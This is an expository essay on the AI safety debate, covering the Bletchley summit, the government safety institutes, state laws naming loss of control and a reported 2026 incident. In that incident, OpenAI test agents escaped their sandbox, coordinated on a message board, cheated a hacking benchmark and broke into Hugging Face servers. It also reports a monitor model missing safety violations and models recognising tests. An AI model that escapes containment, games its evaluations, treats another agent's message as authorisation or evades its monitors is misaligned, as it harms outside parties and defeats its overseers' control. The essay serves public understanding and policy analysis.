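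Guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, and the study compares optimists with pessimists about extinction, not safety researchers with people who study discrimination. Differences in values may matter more between those last two groups. Values clearly mattered more when the podcast guests discussed AI companions, because the guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that people fear extinction because they have unusual values.

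The social part of the critics' case is stronger. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, examines AI safety as a community with its own way of deciding what counts as knowledge. It traces how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety came together, and describes how the ideas spread through online community-building (career advice and web forums), forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. A student might meet the argument on a forum, get career advice from people who already accept it, and win a prize for extending it. If many safety researchers came in this way, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the conclusion separately.

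Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that AI safety researchers, by building their own intellectual world, shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. But AI ethics researchers also keep mostly to themselves, and insularity doesn't explain the views of Hinton or Bengio, who had made their careers in ordinary academic computer science.

### How stories of risk reach governments

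*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three "sociotechnical imaginaries", a term scholars of science and technology use for shared pictures of the future that institutions come to act on. It draws on one text for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute foresees extinction unless governments build an "off switch" for superintelligence. The investor Marc Andreessen foresees abundance unless regulators get in the way. DAIR foresees growing inequality unless communities can refuse harmful technology. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each picture presents the future as nearly fixed and its own remedy as the only way out, so governments seem to have fewer options than they do.

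They see traces of such thinking in policy. Biden's executive order, for example, based regulation on the amount of computation used in training, as if more computation simply meant more danger. They think Britain's AI Security Institute does better, because it studies misuse and bias as well as loss of control. But they admit that they don't know how the ideas reach policymakers, and a resemblance between a manifesto and a law is weak evidence of influence, as is any other evidence from timing. Their reading of the critics is also uncharitable. They say that this line of thought tends to treat governance as futile, yet in its answer to the pause letter DAIR mostly demands regulation, and denies that the race to build larger models is "a preordained path".

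### Attempts at reconciliation

Some researchers had tried to connect the two concerns before the letters came out. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, argued in 2019 that it was a mistake to divide AI's problems into near-term and long-term, because the two are connected. For example, a rule that lets patients demand an explanation from a diagnostic program gives engineers a reason to build models that people can understand. Controlling a much more powerful system would also require such models. Ó hÉigeartaigh later signed the pause letter.

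After the letters, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher proposed separating the evaluation of a risk from the politics of risk, so that whether AI could escape control is treated as a different question from who gains from talking about it. This is good advice, since much of the 2023 dispute came from people treating an answer to one question as an answer to the other. The argument about distraction is also partly a disagreement about probability, because people who think extinction is science fiction resent the time spent on it, while those who think it has a serious chance of happening don't consider that time a distraction.

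In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded the Cambridge centre on existential risk and signed the March letter, criticised *Nature*'s editors for wanting people to stop talking about doomsday because AI poses risks today. A present risk does not make a future one less likely. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This principle needs some limit, or people would have to take any sufficiently horrible story seriously. By 2023, though, many leading researchers thought an AI disaster had a real chance of happening.

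The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed a more ambitious link between present harms and existential risk. She described an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until some shock brings it down. Most accounts of existential risk are instead "decisive", with a single event such as a takeover. Her scenario, as Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. For example, faked videos might teach voters to trust no news while automation empties a region of jobs. A cyberattack on the banks that the country might once have survived could then start a collapse. On this view, work on disinformation or surveillance is also work on existential risk.

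The pause letter itself cited a paper with a related idea, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which looked for ways existing AI could worsen dangers that already threaten humanity. For example, a recommendation system could do this by spreading rumours during a pandemic, even if it isn't intelligent.

Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios leave out resistance, because they show each harm feeding the next while people only watch. He argues that people interpret what is happening, organise, strike and pass laws, which can slow or reverse the process. He is right that societies are not passive, and the DAIR reply is an example of people pushing back. But resistance can fail or come too late, and Jedlička himself expects that fear of approaching superintelligence could cause serious conflict before any such machine exists.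 Kasirzadeh's account only needs collapse to be possible, not inevitable. Its main difficulty is measurement, because nobody knows how many small harms add up to a catastrophe, or whether they would.

### Positions in 2026

Some of the original critics have not changed their position. Bender (2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, either now or in the near future. This is a useful warning about marketing, but it doesn't address the fear of losing control, because whether an agent breaks into a company's servers doesn't depend on what we call it.

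Others think the critics' scorn was politically harmful. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to engage with what AI may become and has ceded the debate to the right. It quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who said that the left had "completely abdicated their role" in discussing humanity's long-range future. Achiam has an interest in people taking his employer's products seriously. But the critics of 2023 wanted workers and the public to have a say over AI, and that is harder to win if they regard the debate as science fiction.

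Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) propose a position between the camps in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They published it on 10 November to announce a research organisation, STABL. Two of them had argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than a separate species. The new essay sorts views by whether their holders take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a capable model and any effect on the world.

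Many AI executives take AI's power seriously but ignore the obstacles, expecting superintelligence to overcome them. Kapoor and colleagues observe that some of the industry's fiercest critics share this view and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. People in the opposite quadrant defend existing professions and institutions against AI. The "missing" quadrant is for people who take both AI's power and the obstacles seriously. In medicine, for example, some people expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and others reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would then ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

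"Stochastic Parrots" has no obvious place on their chart. DAIR wants to redistribute power rather than defend the status quo, and it doubts much of what the companies claim for AI. Kapoor and colleagues do offer something to both sides of the 2023 dispute, because they want to measure specific harms as well as progress toward AI that improves itself. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. The team plans to repeat the tests with newer models, which seems wise given how quickly the models are improving.

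The argument about obstacles applies well to fears of gradual handover, because hospitals, courts and firms decide how quickly to delegate and can refuse. It applies less well to fears of a system that acts without anyone's permission. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did not need an institution to adopt them first. Kapoor and colleagues want society to rely on many defences, of which alignment is only one, and they call resilience the most neglected. Against such a break-in, resilience would mean ordinary precautions that also work against human criminals, such as better-secured servers and quicker detection.

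## The Bletchley summit and the government safety institutes

In September 2023 the British government announced that its coming summit on AI safety would discuss the dangers of misusing frontier models, the most capable AI models of the time, and of losing control of them. In a speech on 26 October explaining why, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could "lose control of AI completely", though nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. A week later ministers, company heads and researchers met at Bletchley Park, the country house where Turing and Good had worked on German codes.

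Fear of losing control of AI was therefore one of the official reasons for the summit, as it had been for the AAAI panel. Sunak also had the more ordinary motive of promoting Britain. He had said in June that he wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and hosting the first summit was an easy way to pursue that goal.

### What the governments signed

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier AI carries large risks, both from possible deliberate misuse and from possible "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They said the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where misuse is a more obvious danger than loss of control, and did not mention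 superintelligence or extinction.

The preamble to the EU's AI Act repeats the phrase about control word for word. EU negotiators settled the relevant chapter a month after the summit, but the repeated wording is much better evidence of the summit's influence than the timing alone. It also shows which "international approaches" the preamble refers to.

China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, at a time when the United States was restricting the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Signing committed China only to more talks. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that states should help test new models before release. So the Chinese government accepted loss of control as a shared problem but gave no sign that it would let foreigners inspect its models.

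Before the summit began, more than 100 organisations and campaigners, including Britain's Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. They complained that the organisers had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that the agenda favoured remote risks over current harms, such as people being fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan.

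They were right about the agenda. Both items in the governments' plan for further work after Bletchley were about frontier AI, although the governments also listed fairness, bias, privacy and human oversight and called them critically important.

### What the safety institutes do

Sunak turned a task force set up earlier that year into an AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute at the summit, as Privacy Laws & Business reported in *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). Both institutes test models, do research and advise their governments.

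A test usually starts when a company gives an institute access to a model before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often give the American institute versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of one, and the evaluators want to know what it could do if somebody got around the refusal. They set the model tasks and tell the company what they found, so that it can fix problems before release. They may test the model again afterward.

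Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. It gives away much of its testing software. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Of the seven research areas the institute lists as examples, three are clearly about loss of control: whether models behave as intended, how to oversee a model that doesn't, and whether models can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. Two others, cyberattacks and the strength of safeguards, are about misuse.

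The institute found that AI can complete increasingly long cyber tasks alone, with length measured roughly by how long a task would take a person. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 in under five. Over two years, doubling every eight months multiplies the length by 8, while doubling every five months multiplies it by about 28. The finding supports both fears, because a criminal could direct such a model, and the model could also use the same skills without anyone directing it.

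*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, review transcripts for known safety violations. The model missed them in 19% of the transcripts, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Companies increasingly rely on AI to monitor AI, so it is worrying that more information made the monitor worse. The model also suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

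The institute also advises ministers. In a letter of 29 November 2026 to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's caveat that the institute's directors remained "highly uncertain". Burnham now wants an agreement on human control from the G20 group of large economies.

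The British institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that its American counterpart doesn't either. Access can also depend on a foreign government. The Trump administration for a time barred testers outside the United States from American frontier models, and as of October 2026 the British institute had only recently resumed testing them, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

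Even so, companies use the British institute's work. Transformer found that documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with new models listed several weaknesses the institute had discovered. Its testing is useful, but it works best with companies that want to find their own faults. If a company and the institute disagreed about whether a model was safe, the company would decide.

### The International AI Safety Reports

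The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a shared review of the evidence, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The resulting International AI Safety Report does not recommend policies. Its first full edition came out in January 2025. The second followed in February 2026, with over 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

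The International AI Safety Report 2025 defined loss of control as a hypothetical situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 definition also covers cases where people could regain control but only at extreme cost. This slightly broader definition is more sensible because a country that has to shut down its power grid for a month to get rid of an AI system has lost control in any useful sense.

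The first edition found broad agreement that existing systems were not capable enough to cause loss of control. Its evidence of danger came mainly from experiments in which models deceived people or tried to disable oversight. By the second edition, models had become better at planning and at telling a test from real use. The experts saw early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but these were still too weak to cause it. They also worried that AI agents, which act by themselves, give people fewer chances to prevent damage. *AI Safety Report 2026*, from heise online, highlights this concern.

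In the International AI Safety Report, experts disagree mostly about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, others think it likely, and others give it a modest chance but want to prepare because the harm would be so great. Much of the disagreement is about whether future systems will be inclined to undermine control as well as able to. An experiment can show that a model is able to hide its actions, but it is much harder to show what a more capable model would do in an untested situation. The reports are therefore more useful on capabilities than on the probability of a catastrophe. The 2026 edition also came out before that summer's break-ins by AI agents, which happened outside the artificial settings that supplied most of its evidence.

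### From safety to opportunity and security

The host governments changed the names and emphasis of later summits. The AI *Safety* Summit at Bletchley led to a meeting in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and then to the AI *Action* Summit in Paris in February 2025. In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, and France announced investments in data centres.

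Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris text over concerns about national security and global governance, according to Startups Magazine. But their reasons were quite different. Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text did too little on security.

India hosted the next meeting, the AI *Impact* Summit, in February 2026. Its organisers built the programme around people, planet and progress, with much attention to what poorer countries could gain from AI. The second International AI Safety Report was meant to inform the discussions, but safety was now one subject among several. Researchers gave safety more attention. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, devoted a section to assessing loss-of-control risk.

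Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, emphasised weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, which are all forms of misuse, and said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute is therefore a poor example of the balanced approach for which Oldenburg and Papyshev praised it.

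The institute still kept its research on control after the name change. The new name made misuse more prominent, and the institute dropped bias, a central concern of AI ethics. Civil-society groups had feared in 2023 that bias would be pushed aside, but the stated reason for the change was national security, so it is weak evidence that fear of losing control of AI displaced work on bias.

The American institute changed more. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and in May 2026 it also dropped "Safety" from the name of the associated consortium of companies and universities. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists the consortium's six new working groups. One covers bias and the limitations of generative tools and another covers chemical and biological security, but none has loss of control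 in its title.

By May 2026 the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, and no permanent head. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) also found that it had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people told the news agency that reporting to the White House might bring the institute more influence and money. But outsiders cannot check its work if it doesn't publish, and its conclusions may now have to please the president's advisers.

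### Laws that name loss of control

American states have gone further than the summits, but not as far as some legislators wanted. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a powerful model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish and report information.

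SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Two of these three cases concern what a model does by itself. Developers must also explain how they deal with models that get round oversight inside the company. Fear of losing control is therefore at least as important in this law as fear of misuse.

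Under the reporting rule, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so a model that broke into another company's servers but hurt nobody would not meet that clause. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, went through a similar change. The legislature had passed a version that banned releasing a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, legislators dropped that ban and moved the text close to California's. Drafters in both states kept wording that reflects the fear of losing control of AI but removed the strongest power to act on it.

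The table compares these laws with two federal measures.

| Measure | Which models or developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the fullest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
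| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Models above a classified threshold of hacking ability | None; companies may let the government test a model for up to 30 days before release |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives | Developers training models with more than 10^26 operations | Disclosure of risks, outside audits and incident reports |

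The threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's.

The phrase may soon appear in British law as well. A clause now in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the government gather information when "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Miller, in *Cyber security*, links the clause to the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face and objects that a business cannot lose oversight it never had. He also reports that a minister, asked for an example of what the clause would cover, said he might have to reply by letter. The clause responds directly to fear of losing control, but the loss it addresses is modest, closer to a malfunctioning office program than to Bostrom's superintelligence.

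### The federal position

The federal government has preferred voluntary measures and has tried to keep states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that a bill much like California's was "unfixable", and the bill died.

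Trump's order of June 2026 was a partial change of course. Anthropic had alarmed officials by holding back its Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order rests almost entirely on national security and misuse, and it rules out compulsory licensing. Agencies select models for review by their hacking ability, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its overseers would not qualify for review.

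The accord that Trump announced with AI companies on 29 September 2026 is harder to classify, because it followed reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, but ABP Live's *AI Gets New Name* singles out cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The companies promised internal safeguards, teams to supervise them, outside evaluators and oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but in practice nobody can enforce it.

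The government can still restrict AI models even though the rules are voluntary. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and that the institute's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. The administration acted when it saw a threat to national security, but it had not published a standard that a company could have tried to meet.

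Congress may now go further, since Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, but Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, has proposed keeping stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she is also adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. If they pass, federal law will regulate the process that Good called an intelligence explosion for the first time.

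## The 2026 incidents and the companies' call to slow down

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The White House accord and the British clause on AI agents both followed this break-in. People who feared losing control of AI could now cite an attack on a real company, having previously relied mostly on arguments, forecasts and laboratory experiments. By mid-September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all publicly backed slower AI development.

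### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking, using a test with 898 tasks. Each agent worked in a sealed-off virtual computer, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact agents on other tasks. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol took a smaller part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the main events, which began during training two months earlier:

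| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a first message for other agents on an internal OpenAI service |
| 26 May | An agent gets onto the internet without permission; around this time an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the service, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service; agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
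| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken into its systems |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

Hugging Face had found and stopped the intruders before OpenAI knew that they were its own agents. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", but its scale became clear only on 26 August, when the company and outside investigators published reports. The investigators found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios'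 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

The agents were trying to cheat. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours. They then spent days on ways to trick the scoring program, because they believed it also checked how an agent had reached its answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack on Hugging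 Face did not improve their scores. This is the same kind of failure as the robot vacuum cleaner that cleans up the same dirt twice, but here it harmed a company that had nothing to do with the task.

One agent called the activity "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning and declined to join in. Another recognised that nobody had authorised it to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it took the message as permission and went ahead.

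The outside investigators, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI chose the period they examined, 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the training runs in May and most of the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own network. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review such investigations, with permission to run the models and study the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their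 users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

### Loss of control or poor containment

There is a good case that the break-in was mainly a failure of containment. A team at OpenAI had seen warning signs in late May, but the people who handled the crash in July did not understand their significance. OpenAI had tools that read a model's written reasoning and flag bad behaviour, but did not run them on this test. It later estimated that the tools would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI had also left out the instructions and software it uses with its models in ChatGPT. When it put them back, the research model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test fell by a factor of more than 100.

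Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI treats this as a separate problem. It found that one of the model's training runs had rewarded elaborate cheating, which became more common during the run. The hundredfold improvement is also less reassuring when agents can influence each other. It would reduce 600 misbehaving agents out of 1,200 to six, but the agent that waited for permission shows how one of those six might recruit others.

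The break-in is closest to deviation, the mildest of the three degrees of loss of control that Stix and colleagues proposed. It was not loss of control in the strong sense, for which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Hugging Face expelled the agents, and OpenAI stopped the runs and locked the research model away. OpenAI's account mentions no agent that resisted this.

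The EU's code of practice sets a lower standard for loss of control, which is met when people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. By that standard, OpenAI probably did lose control for more than a week. It could have switched the agents off at any time but did not know that it should. The factory owner in Wiener's bottle factory example was in the same position. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule would have made a large difference in July, but faster agents will leave less time to respond.

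Similar cases at other companies make it harder to blame one careless company. Anthropic and Meta both said after July that their models had hacked real systems during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which it had told its models that they were in a simulation, although a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. This partly excused the models, but Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

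OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agreed in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that it might be the last one we get. It could be the last one this clear, since a more capable group of agents might hide better. But METR's count suggests that companies are getting plenty of smaller warnings, so the greater danger for now is probably that they will fail to act on them, as OpenAI did in May.

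### The petition and a resignation

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published the petition "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers that day, and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported a higher total the next day. The signers included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

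The signers wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One such tool might be a reliable way to check that a competitor has stopped a training run. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The petition was about AI that automates AI research, not break-ins, so its date alone does not show that the Hugging Face incident prompted it.

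Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the signers turned to the government. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but none wants to slow down alone. That reluctance was also one of Anthropic's reasons in February for dropping its promise to pause. Sam Altman said on 29 July that he too had discussed the need to slow AI development.

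People who build AI had expressed alarm before. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis had all signed the statement on extinction in 2023, but it required nothing of them. The 2026 petition, which many ordinary staff signed, asked for the means to restrain the signers' own employers.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives expressed more fear in private than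 to the press.

Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, and he still thought its efforts were sincere. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he told The Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He objected more to the race between companies than to any particular decision at Anthropic. He had concluded that competition makes compromises on safety inevitable, so no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

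Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. Joe Carlsmith made public an estimate of about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in 2022, but his estimate was for a less extreme outcome, the disempowerment of humanity, and covered the whole period up to 2070. These numbers are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases.

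Hubinger's other admission is better evidence. He said that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not on track to have one. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports this part of the exchange. As head of alignment research, Hubinger is in a position to know whether his company has a plan, and he had no obvious interest in telling the public that it does not.

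### Amodei's essay

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and it is the beginning of what Good had called an intelligence explosion. His second reason was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

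The essay is unusually good evidence that a particular event had an effect, because Amodei says the break-in changed his mind. He also wrote that every company should act as if the break-in had happened to it, and he mentioned the incidents at Anthropic, even though he had an incentive to treat the break-in as the failure of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in this order:

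1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this may be illegal without the government's help.
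3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The evaluators matter most at first, because a promise to slow down is worth little if competitors cannot tell whether the company is keeping it.

Amodei wrote that under "pacing", companies would continue to train models and make technical progress, but would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

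He also said that a slowdown had made little sense to him when people proposed one in 2023, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any serious way, so studying the dangers of AI in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in interesting ways that researchers can learn from. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

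This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research. It is less convincing as an objection to the 2023 open letter, which called for time partly to set up regulators, liability rules and shared standards. That work takes years and does not require access to a dangerous model. Amodei himself writes that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing", and this was just as true in 2023. Waiting until the models are worth studying also leaves less time before they become dangerous.

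### The replies and what the companies did

Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access. Musk replied only "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. None of the three endorsed the whole plan, and only Altman committed to any action.

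OpenAI had already slowed down before the essay. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. In September it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after an incident in which, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, an internal model got onto the internet without authorisation.

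Anthropic agreed in October that METR would assess its models and safety practices. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and had paused the general release of new frontier models. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

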